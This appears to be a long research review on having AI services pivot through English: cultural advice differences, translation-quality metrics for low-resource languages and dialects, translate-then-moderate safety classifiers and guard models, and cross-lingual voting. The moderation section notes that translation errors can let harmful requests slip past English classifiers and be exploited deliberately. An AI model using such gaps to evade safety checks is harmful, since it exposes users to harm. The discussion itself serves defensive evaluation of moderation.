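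None of this shows that the assumptions a model makes in Bengali are right. Powdthavee compared the models' ratings with indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, not with the judgements of people who speak these languages.

### A native-speaker persona

Won and Hu tested a simpler fix: having the service tell the model, in English, to answer as a native speaker of the user's language. As described earlier, this closed only about a third of the gap in how often models recommended confrontation. They also compared the advice that models wrote freely.

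One question was about a boyfriend who always responds to criticism by saying "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship, not to attack him. When it answered in English in the role of a native Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility and stop defending himself.

Across eight models and 12 languages, the persona's advice used more friendly and positive words but addressed the other person's feelings less. It was also less concrete. A model scored the replies on eight kinds of practical guidance, such as planning what to do or thinking through the consequences, and the persona's replies generally offered less. The drop was largest for questions about friends and work.

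Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Won and Hu kept only the questions whose translations stayed closest to the English, the persona still scored lower on all eight kinds of guidance in all 12 languages. Other wordings of the persona instruction gave similar results, and seven of the eight differences had the same direction when a second model was used as a judge.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* found that naming the culture in English often matched national opinion better than using the local language. That finding and the Korean result can both hold, because the study scored short survey answers. A label can help a model pick the most common opinion in a country without leading it to write the advice it would have written in Korean. The label "native Korean speaker" also leaves out the user's age, family and workplace. A pivot that passed on such details might do better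 than the persona did, though Won and Hu did not test one.

The persona preserved some differences between languages. Where models recommended confrontation more often when answering in the language itself, the persona tended to recommend it more often too.

### Reasoning in the language of the culture

A service could also keep the question in English and have the model reason in the language of the culture the question is about. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, trained models to choose between reasoning in English and reasoning in that language. For each of several thousand cultural questions, a model wrote one reasoning trace in each language. Another model scored the answers, and the researchers trained the first model on the trace that led to the better answer, discarding ties. All the traces came from the model itself or a version of it trained to reason in other languages,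 so the training added no new cultural facts.

The researchers then used 1,696 questions, all in English, about customs in 45 regions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training:

| Model | With a reasoning trace | Without a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 70.9 → 72.7 | 68.8 → 68.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 78.2 → 81.6 | 75.5 → 76.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.3 → 82.0 | 78.8 → 80.5 |

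Ye and colleagues argue that the advantage of the local language won't disappear as models grow. On cultural questions, switching languages corrected more of the trained models' answers than it spoiled, by a similar margin at all three model sizes. On school maths, that margin shrank as the models grew.

The table gives less support to this argument. The largest model gained only 0.7 points with a reasoning trace but 1.7 points without one, so its training must have helped in some way unrelated to the language of the trace. The two smaller models support the argument better, because they improved mainly when they reasoned.

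After training, the 14B model recalled fewer cultural facts per question in its reasoning traces (2.8, down from 3.4), but 55% of them were correct, up from 49%. This suggests that reasoning in the local language may help by bringing up fewer irrelevant or mistaken associations.

English isn't always worse for local knowledge. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, English had a slight advantage even on facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of the test languages. Customs may depend more on language than facts about companies or lawyers do, but the studies also used different models and methods.

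### When training makes languages more alike

Developers can also try to make a model treat all languages alike without translating anything. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) examined how this affects local answers by applying four methods to Gemma 3 12B. Three methods trained the model further, for example on translated instructions or on pairs of translations to make their hidden states more similar. The fourth steered the model towards English, using the same method as Lim and colleagues.

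The researchers tested each version in six languages on two kinds of questions. Academic questions, which have the same answer everywhere, measured how well knowledge transferred between languages. Questions about everyday life, with the name of the country removed, measured localisation. All four methods raised average accuracy on the academic questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and lowered it on the everyday ones. The method that lost the most on everyday questions, 3.4 points, gained only 1.9 points on the academic ones. The trained models also chose British or American answers to everyday questions more often than the original model did.

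All four methods would have looked like improvements if they had been tested only on academic questions. An English pivot could also look like an improvement if its developers measured only agreement between languages or accuracy on universal facts.

Han and colleagues recovered part of the loss by steering the model at two of its 48 layers. They moved its hidden states towards English at layer 20, where this helped most with academic questions, and towards the local culture at layer 28. Together, the two changes improved both academic and cultural answers. But the models with the strongest alignment training responded less to steering and still chose more British and American answers than the original model.

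This kind of steering couldn't bring back some of the cultural knowledge lost in alignment training. The researchers conclude that the knowledge is gone for good, but another method might recover it. Pre-translation doesn't carry this risk, because it leaves the model unchanged. A Korean user whose question loses its context in translation can still get a local answer by mentioning Korea.

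## How far does translation quality limit the method in low-resource languages and dialects?

In pre-translation, users can't see or correct the English text, so the service's operators have to judge the translator from test results. These are usually averages that count every sentence equally, but a moral verdict can depend on a single sentence. If a translator changes the meaning of 1% of sentences, independently of one another, about 18% of 20-sentence stories (1 − 0.99²⁰) will contain at least one mistranslated sentence.

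### How researchers score translations

The simplest scores compare a translation with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. BLEU measures what share of the translation's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appear in the reference. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the translation is too short. chrF compares short sequences of characters instead, so a word with a slightly different ending still gets partial credit. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

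Suppose a woman asks whether to let her brother move back into the family home, and the reference for one of her sentences is "My brother hit my father and then left the house". Ignoring punctuation and capitals, two possible translations score as follows:

| Translation | Words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My brother struck my dad and then left the house | 8 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 47 |
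| My father hit my brother and then left the house | 10 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 54 |

The translation that blames the father scores slightly higher than the correct one, because it contains exactly the same words as the reference. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where one reversal like this would hardly change the score.

Learned metrics such as COMET, xCOMET and MetricX are neural networks that predict how people would rate a translation. They can treat "struck" and "hit" as near-synonyms. Some versions, called quality estimation, need only the original and the translation, so a service can run them on messages that have no reference translation. Human annotators can mark the type and severity of each error, or rate how much of the meaning survives. Human annotation is slow and expensive, so most large comparisons rely on automatic scores.

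Learned metrics catch many but not all serious translation errors. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human ratings for the Swedish-English and Italian-Romanian language pairs. The metrics usually agreed with people when a translation meant the opposite of the original, but they scored translations too high when only one key word was wrong. For example, a Swedish sentence about cucumbers became "One of the tomatoes grew bigger", which deserves 2 out of 5 under the rating guidelines.

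Other studies found blind spots for the kinds of error that could change a verdict:

- **Negation.** *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of errors in translated farm machinery manuals, cites a test in which even a strong quality estimation model missed removed negations.
- **Who did what.** *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) found that translation systems with high scores still often made one person look like several.
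- **Modality.** "She had to leave the child alone" and "she chose to leave the child alone" call for different judgements. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) lists modality among the details that a fluent translation can get wrong while staying close to the reference.
- **Idiom and slang.** In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), xCOMET gave high scores to social media translations that people had rated as poor in 29% of all samples. The worst translations were often word-for-word ones.

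Large language models may judge translations better than the automatic metrics xCOMET and MetricX. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the company Cohere, reports that these metrics no longer track human ratings well and that the strongest language models do better. But a language model can only judge a translation from Khmer if it understands Khmer.

### Results into and out of English

Meta's Omnilingual MT (Alastruey et al.) translates from about 1,600 languages, more than any other system with published test results. The table compares its 8-billion-parameter version with Llama 3 70B, a much larger general-purpose model. It groups languages by how much translated text exists for training and gives scores in chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and word pairs.

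| Translated text available | Omnilingual MT, into English | Llama 3 70B, into English | Omnilingual MT, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65.1 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| Medium | 53.5 | 47.6 | 45.8 |
| Low | 38.7 | 33.3 | 30.8 |
| Very low | 27.6 | 26.2 | 18.8 |
| Zero | 21.6 | 24.0 | 12.6 |

Alastruey and colleagues conclude that models can often interpret a language they can't reliably write. Routing through English requires both abilities, because the system has to translate the question into English and the answer back. The chrF++ scores for translation into and out of English aren't strictly comparable, though, because the metric behaves differently in different target languages.

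The researchers also estimated how people would rate translations of the Bible into English from 1,560 languages. About 130 languages reached their "good" threshold of 3.5 out of 5, and 440 reached the "passable" threshold of 2.5, roughly twice as many as with Meta's earlier system. "Passable" means that the core meaning survives in most cases, so a language can reach that threshold even if many of its sentences are mistranslated in ways that lose the core meaning. The estimates are based on MetricX scores, so they can miss the same errors that MetricX misses.

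General-purpose models translate many of Ghana's languages poorly. In *Nsanku*, Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 43 of these languages, using 200 Bible verses per language. They don't state the direction of translation, but file names such as "twi-eng" suggest it was into English. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 24.6 on BLEU and 29.2 on chrF. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 came next, and all three models' scores varied widely between languages. Averaged over both metrics and all 19 models, the score was 25.7 for Siwu, 21.8 for Twi, 16.5 for Ewe and 11.7 for Nkonya.

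Siwu has far fewer speakers than Twi, so its lead is surprising. Moore and colleagues suspect that the quality of the Bible translations affected the scores. They also warn that some models may have seen these texts in training. If the models were translating into English, they could have recognised a verse from a few names and recalled a published version. They couldn't do that with a user's account of a quarrel with a landlord, so the Bible results may overstate how well routing through English would work.

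Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, looked for reasons why quality drops. They tested 15 models on 22 language pairs with 3,000 examples each. COMET scores fell clearly for most models when they translated from Khmer into English or from English into Tamil. The researchers then measured how much of each model's vocabulary a language uses:

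token activation rate = distinct tokens used in a sample of the language / all tokens in the vocabulary

In one small Qwen 3 model, a sample of Arabic used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in the vocabulary, an activation rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low rates in nearly every model. The correlation between activation rate and COMET score, a measure of translation quality, ranged from 0.32 to 0.72, depending on the model.

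This doesn't show that a small vocabulary causes bad translations. A language with little training text would tend to have both few tokens and poor translations, so adding tokens alone might not help. The rate is also only a rough guide to the amount of training text. In one model with published data, Portuguese had a higher rate than English, although the training text contained six times as much English as Portuguese.

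Translation out of English can fail completely. In *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked two small models to translate English into Konkani, a language of western India. Without examples, the models often wrote something closer to Marathi or Hindi, and some chrF++ scores were close to 1 out of 100. Examples of correct translations raised the better model's score to about 30. A service that translated its answers this way might reach a consistent verdict in English but return it in the wrong language.

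### Dialects, mixed languages and informal spelling

Arabic has plenty of training text, but much of it is in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. People are more likely to describe a family quarrel in Egyptian, Moroccan or another regional variety. In *LQM* (2026), errors of meaning made up 68% to 92% of the total weight of errors when models translated Arabic dialects into English. These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the translations were wrong. The models had the most trouble with idioms and expressions tied to local culture.

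In translation from English, the problem was more often that the Arabic sounded wrong for the region. Such errors made up 71% of the total for the Emirati dialect. They matter less when English is used as a pivot, because a reply that is too formal can still give the right verdict.

Models can also do poorly when they work directly in a dialect, without translation. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) gave 19 open models exam questions in five Arabic dialects, and they did substantially worse than in Modern Standard Arabic or English. The leading models may be much better. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a model acting as judge gave GPT-5 between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 5 for translating Modern Standard Arabic into various national dialects. But this test measured how well GPT-5 could write the dialects, and routing through English requires understanding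 them.

Park, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech*, also tested writing in dialect. They had five models translate standard Korean into the speech of Jeolla, Gyeongsang and Jeju. Without help, some models produced the intended dialect only 2% of the time and otherwise stayed close to standard Korean. Earlier research they cite found that translating dialect into standard Korean was easier. That is encouraging for routing through English, but Park and colleagues did not test translation into English.

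Overlap scores are especially misleading for dialects. In an example from Park and colleagues where the target was Jeju dialect, a sentence that almost copied the standard Korean scored 53 on BLEU, while one that used features of other dialects scored 28. Swiss German has no standard spelling, so a correct translation may spell many words differently from the reference. Park and colleagues cite research in which wrong translations worded like the reference often scored higher than correct ones.

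Non-standard spelling also makes the user's message harder for a model to interpret. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling, and a model may split an unusual spelling into fragments it has rarely seen. Others code-switch, mixing languages within a conversation or even a sentence. In Hindi typed in Latin letters, "office me" can mean "in the office", but a system that takes it for English will read "me" as the speaker. A pipeline that first assigns each message to one language can therefore make mistakes before translation begins. Test sets of edited sentences or Bible verses would not reveal these problems.

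### Translation errors in English reasoning

A model that reasons in English has to translate the question into English in its trace. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the model's wrong answers involve a mistake in this translation.

Researchers gave open reasoning models 250 school maths problems in languages ranging from French to Malayalam, and 198 much harder science questions in Danish and five Indian languages. They used a system prompt and a ready-made opening phrase to make the models reason either in English or in the language of the question. Reasoning in English was usually more accurate, and its advantage was greater in low-resource languages and on the science questions. When reasoning in English, the models also checked results, broke problems into smaller steps and changed approach more often.

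One Hindi math problem shows how reasoning in English can fail. Mike has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. He sends each of the others two five-page letters a week and takes six minutes per page. When the model reasoned in Hindi, it correctly calculated 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or three hours. When it reasoned in English, it wrote that he sends two letters a week, omitting that each person gets two, and answered two hours.

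Saji and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to examine the wrong answers that another model, QwQ-32B, gave when reasoning in English. On the maths problems, GPT-4o-mini attributed 30% of the wrong answers in high-resource languages to translation, and 77% of those in low-resource languages. On the science questions, the share ranged from 33% to 44%.

These are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers. Suppose a model gets 95% of problems right in a high-resource language and 80% in a low-resource one. Translation would then account for wrong answers on 1.5% of all problems in the high-resource language (0.30 × 5%) and 15.4% in the low-resource one (0.77 × 20%).

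Native speakers checked 150 of the judge's decisions in Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam, and agreed with 77% of them. The judge was wrong about roughly a fifth of the cases it attributed to translation, but it missed about as many cases that translation did cause, so its estimate of the overall share caused by translation may still be close to correct for these languages. The researchers did not report a similar check for high-resource languages.

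A more basic problem is that the judge only had to decide whether the English trace omitted or mistranslated something from the question, not whether the model would have answered correctly by reasoning in the original language. A model that misreads a Malayalam problem in English may misread it in Malayalam too. The results are good evidence that mistranslation is common among the errors in low-resource languages, but they don't show that reasoning in the user's language would prevent most of those errors.

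### The pivot is most needed where translation is worst

Models' answers tend to be least reliable in languages with little training text, so routing through English could help most there. But translators also make the most mistakes in those languages, and each mistake raises the bound on disagreement between users.

Even a poor translator can help if the model understands the language less well than the translator does. Kang and colleagues' results with Qwen3-4B, which misread most Swahili maths problems but few German ones, give a rough estimate of how accurate the translator must be. If the model gets every mistranslated problem wrong, pre-translation breaks even when the share of problems translated correctly equals the model's accuracy without a translation divided by its accuracy with a correct one. That share is 33% for Swahili (29.3 / 88.0) and 98% for German (88.0 / 89.6). A stronger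 model that already reads Swahili well would need a much better translator.

Pivoting through English is therefore most useful for languages that a specialised translator handles well and the main model does not. The table of translation scores suggests that many languages with a medium or low amount of translated text fit this description, because Omnilingual MT clearly outscored Llama 3 on them. Its advantage nearly disappeared for languages with very little translated text and reversed for those with none. Neither route is reliable for speakers of those languages.

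### Checking the translation before using it

A service could estimate the translation quality of every message and route a message through English only when the score is high enough. Alastruey and colleagues built a quality estimation model, BLASER 3, that accepts source text in more than 1,600 languages. For translations into English, its scores had an average correlation of 0.65 with human ratings, compared with 0.52 for MetricX.

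Such a filter would reduce errors without eliminating them. Suppose the translator changes the meaning of 150 in 1,000 messages, and the filter catches 70% of those but also rejects 10% of the good translations. It would reject 190 messages and pass 810, 45 of which (5.6%) would still have the wrong meaning. The remaining errors might be the most harmful, since a sentence that has lost a "not" still reads fluently. According to INVAR-Agri, simple rules can find wrong numbers and units with high precision, but it is hard to write a rule that detects when a translation blames the wrong person.

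Another option is to translate the English back into the user's language and ask whether the result is right. This would probably catch the reversal of brother and father. It would not catch a wrong guess about gender in Turkish, because "he hit his boss" and "she hit her boss" translate to the same Turkish sentence. The check also depends on translation out of English, so a Konkani speaker might have to approve a text that is partly in Marathi. Users would find it easier to answer a short question about the most important fact, such as who hit whom, than to check a whole story. None of these studies tested whether users notice such errors.

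The service can also answer directly instead of pivoting through English. In German this has little downside, because the model already reads the language well. In a language like Nkonya, answering directly may be no more reliable than pivoting, so the service could tell the user that it may have misunderstood and ask for the main facts again, in another language if the user knows one. The service should choose between these options for each message, because a translator that handles a formal letter in Arabic may still fail on a voice note in Moroccan dialect.

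## Can safety moderation rely on an English translation?

Many services check messages with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless. They need one most in languages where the main model doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, as with Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba. In translate-then-moderate, the service translates each message into English and runs the classifier on the translation, but the main model may still receive the original. A translation error can then let a harmful request through to a model that understands it. This is much less likely with full pre-translation, because the main model also receives only the English.

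### Why a provider would translate first

A classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Most languages have few such examples, but translation systems already cover many of these languages. With a single English classifier, the provider also has only one set of rules and one blocking threshold to maintain.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared the two designs on toxic and hateful posts in 17 languages. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random toxic post as more toxic than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Translating first beat off-the-shelf classifiers that read the original in 13 of 16 languages. In four of the 13, all Indian languages, both designs scored below chance, so those wins mean little. Translation won in nine of the ten languages where at least one design beat chance, eight of them by at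 least 0.09. In Ukrainian, for example, it scored 0.85 against 0.64.

The comparison somewhat favours translation, because the researchers used the best of many combinations of translator and classifier for each language. With one fixed classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. It outperformed classifiers trained on posts from the same source as the test in only three of seven languages, so a provider with good local training data has less reason to translate. The advantage of translation grew with translation quality and with the amount of text available in the language.

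### How X-Guard works

The classifiers in Meta's main comparison were small and fairly old. Developers now use guard models, which are language models trained to check requests and replies. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, combined one with a translator to cover 132 languages. Their system has three modules:

1. **Language detection and routing.** This module identifies the language of the message. It sends English straight to the safety evaluator and everything else to the translator.
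2. **Translation.** A translation model turns the message into English. The researchers suspected that it had seen little harmful text in its original training, so they trained it further on translations of such text. They also extended it from about 50 languages to 132.
3. **Safety evaluation.** A model with 3 billion parameters writes a short assessment of the English text, labels it safe or unsafe, and names the type of harm if there is one.

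The researchers tested X-Guard on 500 model-written responses and their translations. It labelled 97.2% correctly in English but only 70.4% across the 132 languages. Other AI models supplied the labels counted as correct, so both figures measure agreement with those models, not with people.

The evaluator was the same in every language, and Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. The translator's average score on BLEU, which measures word overlap, was 39.7 for the languages it originally covered and 19.1 for those the researchers added. But the test texts were originally in English, so some meaning may have been lost before X-Guard received them.

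Upadhayay and Behzadan describe the system as a proof of concept that needs more training before real use. They also compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger model that reads the original text. Each was more accurate than the other in some of the seven non-English languages they tested.

### Classifiers that read the original

A classifier can cover many languages without labelled data in all of them. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) sorted 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing multilingual model represented them. They trained a small classifier on 13 widely used languages, including at least one from each group. They measured its performance by F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most harmful messages and most of the messages it flags are harmful. The larger version averaged 86 out of 100 in English and between 83 and 86 in 11 languages it had not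 been trained on.

In Bansal and Mishra's results for messages in Indian languages, the larger CREST model scored 81.8 on the original messages and 84.9 on English translations. WalledGuard, an English-only classifier of similar size, scored 88.1 on the translations. On this test, translating the messages and using a good English classifier would have worked better than using CREST on the originals.

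More training data in other languages can narrow that gap. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to adapt culturally specific English safety examples to other cultures, then translated the whole dataset into eight languages. The resulting guard model averaged 84.2 across nine languages, compared with 64.2 for a model of the same type trained only on English examples. Most of the gain came from the additional languages, since cultural adaptation alone added only about one point. Both models were tested on the original text, so the comparison doesn't show how well the English-trained model would have done on text translated into English.

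Some recent guard models reportedly cover many more languages, such as Qwen3Guard with 119 languages and dialects. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard's labels matched human ones for 100% of replies in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. With 50 prompts per language, the 95% interval for Swahili runs from about 56% to 81%. The human raters judged Korean translations of the replies, so they could not have noticed any harm that the translation removed.

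Many other tests of these models depend on translation. *AprielGuard* (2025) machine-translated English tests into eight languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports F1 scores of 86 to 88 on a multilingual test made largely from translated English, after training on other translated English data. Such scores may not hold for text that people write directly in those languages.

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, show how much some classifiers could gain from an English version. They used language models to turn questions written by African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts into dialogues in which an AI either follows or breaks a set of safety rules. They then translated the rules and dialogues into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for detecting violations.

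| Guard model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 78.3 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.9 |

The English column shows roughly the results a perfect translator would give, and a real one would do worse. The African texts were machine translations, which may have made them harder to classify than natural writing. Keeping the moderation rules in English avoids part of the loss without translating any messages into English. When Abdullahi and colleagues did this, translating only the test dialogues into African languages, gpt-oss-safeguard's score rose from 78.3 to 84.9.

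### Judging a text the user did not write

When messages are translated before moderation, the classifier receives only the translation, so even a better classifier can't recover what the translator softened or left out. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can both obscure toxic content and introduce it, and advises against treating translation as a neutral preparatory step. People can also exploit translation errors deliberately, in which case average accuracy on ordinary messages overstates the protection.

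The translator may also refuse to translate a toxic post. In Meta's study, a general-purpose language model refused some posts, so the classifier received the refusal instead of the post. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language, although it could make toxicity detection worse in languages with little data. A service should treat a refusal as a reason to check the original message, since the refusal itself will look harmless.

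### Adding a second classifier

A provider can also run a native classifier, one that reads the original text, and block a message if either classifier objects. Suppose translation hides the harm in 10% of harmful messages and the English classifier catches 95% of the rest. It then catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all harmful messages. If the native classifier catches 60%, and the two make independent errors, together they catch

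1 − (1 − 0.855)(1 − 0.60) = 94.2%

Using both classifiers also produces more false alarms. If the English classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and the native one 5%, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%. This increase can matter more than it seems because harmless messages usually far outnumber harmful ones. The table shows the result for 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful.

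| | English classifier alone | Block if either objects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 855 | 942 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 1,980 | 6,831 |

The second classifier catches 87 more harmful messages but blocks 4,851 more harmless ones, or about 56 for each extra harmful message it catches. Real false-alarm rates may be higher than in this example. In AprielGuard's tests on English safety data, most guard models flagged 5% to 21% of harmless items, though some of those tests deliberately include harmless text that looks dangerous.

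The 94.2% figure depends on the two classifiers making independent errors, which is unlikely. Slang and local allusions can cause errors in both a translator and a native classifier. Many native classifiers are also trained on translated English examples, so they may miss the same kinds of harm as an English one.

CultureGuard's training data gives a reason to expect a native-language classifier to make some of the same errors as one that reads English translations. Joshi and colleagues translated each example back into English and discarded it if its safety label had changed. This removes bad translations, but it can also remove accurate ones whose harm is lost when they are translated back. Those examples would best teach a native-language classifier to catch harm that translation hides.

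If the native classifier caught only 20% of the harmful messages that the English one missed, the pair would catch 88.4%, not 94.2%. If it caught none of them, the total would stay at 85.5%. The pair could also do better than 94.2%, because a threat that disappears in translation may be obvious in the original. A provider can measure this by running both classifiers on the same naturally written messages and counting how many of the English classifier's misses the native one catches.

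### Harmless speech that sounds harmful in English

Translation can also make a harmless message look dangerous. In Levantine Arabic, a common term of endearment literally means "may you bury me", expressing the speaker's hope of dying before the loved one. A classifier that receives the literal English might flag it as a sign of suicidal thoughts. Translating the phrase as "my darling" avoids the false alarm, but translating that loosely could also turn a veiled threat into a polite remark.

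A classifier that understood what a message was doing might cope with a literal translation. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that current systems rely too much on how a message looks. They tested five open systems in 11 languages on harmless text that resembled hate speech, such as a reply quoting a hateful remark to condemn it, and on hateful text that contained no slurs or swearing. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling the two apart.

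The table shows the results for two guard models in English, Arabic, and Hindi written in Latin letters.

| | Harmless text flagged | Hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 26% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi | 20% | 77% |
| PolyGuard, English | 61% | 1% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69% | 16% |
| PolyGuard, Hindi | 57% | 40% |

Sabadin and colleagues found that both models missed far less hateful text in English than in Arabic or Hindi. They did not test translation, but this gap suggests that a good translation might greatly improve protection for people who write in those two languages. It would do little to reduce false alarms, which were common in English too. A literal translation could cause more of them by turning local expressions into English ones that sound violent.

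The two models come from different developers, yet both did worst in Arabic and Hindi, which is another reason to doubt that two classifiers make independent errors. The Hindi rows also show why a provider should measure both kinds of error. Both models flagged less harmless text in Hindi than in any other language, which could look like fair treatment, but they also missed the most hate there.

These percentages don't predict error rates on ordinary messages, because the test uses deliberately difficult cases and the guard models were built to judge requests to AI systems, not to detect hate speech. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in arguing that judging by words is not enough.

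They recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to human reviewers who speak them, instead of blocking the messages automatically. In the worked example, a provider could do this whenever only the native classifier flags a message. Reviewers would then check about 4,900 of the 100,000 messages and find 87 harmful ones.

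## Do several languages together work better than English alone?

An English pivot passes on the model's English answer even when that answer is wrong and the model gets the same question right in other languages. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, give an example from school maths. A student has three one-hour classes every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and two two-hour classes every Tuesday and Thursday, and the model must work out his total class hours in a 16-week semester. In English, Qwen2.5-72B counted 10 hours a week instead of 17 and answered 160. In nine of ten other languages, including Swahili and Telugu, it correctly answered 272. A pivot would have given every user the wrong answer, while a vote across the languages would have corrected it.

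### How voting works

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency*, use this procedure:

1. Translate the question, and the instruction to reason step by step, into each chosen language.
2. Have the model answer one or more times in each language, with some randomness so that repeated answers can differ.
3. Convert the final answers to a common form, such as a plain number.
4. Return the most common answer.

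The procedure extends self-consistency, which generates several answers in one language and picks the most common. For tasks with no single right answer, such as summaries, Yu and colleagues suggest grouping the answers by meaning and returning the answer closest to the centre of the largest group.

Gemma 2 9B answered 250 school maths problems ten times in English and once in each of 11 languages. The most common English answer was right for 88.0% of the problems, and the most common answer across the 11 languages was right for 90.8%, a difference of seven problems. The software used to extract the final answers can make a bigger difference. In another experiment with the same model and problems but different extraction software, the English score was 71.6%.

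Adding languages didn't always help. The score peaked at 92.0% with 24 answers and then stayed between 90.4% and 91.6% as the researchers added more answers, up to 110. This drop of one to four problems could be chance. The best set had six languages and averaged 92.1%, compared with 91.3% for all 11, but the researchers picked it from about 2,000 sets by its score on the same problems.

Lai and colleagues made a stricter comparison by giving both methods the same number of answers. Voting across eight languages did slightly worse than English self-consistency for Llama 3.1, but better for Qwen 2.5 once there were at least 16 answers. They also found that a vote among five English solutions, most of them to reworded versions of the question, beat a vote across eight languages in 10 of 12 models on school maths problems and in seven of 12 on competition problems. Much of the benefit of multilingual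 voting may therefore come from asking the question in different ways, which a service can do in English alone.

### Voters that make the same mistakes

Suppose three voters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

If three voters who are each right 70% of the time always err together, their majority is also right 70% of the time, so the extra voters add nothing. If their errors only partly overlap, adding more voters helps at first but soon stops helping. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses voters whose errors depend partly on a shared factor. If that factor accounts for half of the variation, even an unlimited number of these 70% voters will reach only about 77%, which is less than three independent ones would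 reach.

The languages also need to be about equally accurate for voting to help. If English is right 80% of the time and two other languages are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among the three is right only 74.4% of the time, which is worse than English alone, even if their errors are independent.

A model's errors in different languages are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models make the same mistakes more often when they share a developer or a base architecture, and a single model has the same developer and architecture in every language. Its languages also share post-training, translated web pages and much of the internal processing between question and answer. Some independence probably remains, since Farid and colleagues found that a model's answers mostly matched training documents in the same language.

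Even separate models can share too many errors for voting to work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, found a similar gap between languages when they gave hard science questions to three models with 70 billion parameters or more. For Qwen2.5-72B, at least one of four randomly chosen languages gave the right answer on 70.0% of the questions, compared with 65.9% for four English attempts. Errors therefore differed more between languages than between repeated English runs. But a vote among the four languages scored 51.7%, compared with 53.6%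 for a vote among the English attempts. Random sets of languages also did worse than repeated English in the other two models. On hard questions the right answer often appears in only one or two languages, so the others outvote it.

Having a model pick the best answer instead of counting votes favors English again. When Llama 3.1 70B compared its own answers in pairs, the English answer won overall 54% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. The Hungarian answer won 11% of the time when it was right and 14% when it was wrong.

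Voting can fail badly on yes-or-no judgements, which resemble moral verdicts more closely than maths answers do. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether proposed answers to questions were correct. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, it was right 67.0% of the time without voting and 50.4% with a vote across languages, about the same as guessing. When they instead showed the model its conflicting verdicts, with the reasons for each, and asked it to judge again for up to three rounds, its score rose to 72.9%. On questions about cause and effect, this method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 85.5% to 88.6%. The method might also help when a model has misread a dilemma in one language, because the mistake would be visible in its reasons, but it could not settle a dispute between two defensible values.

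### Voting on values

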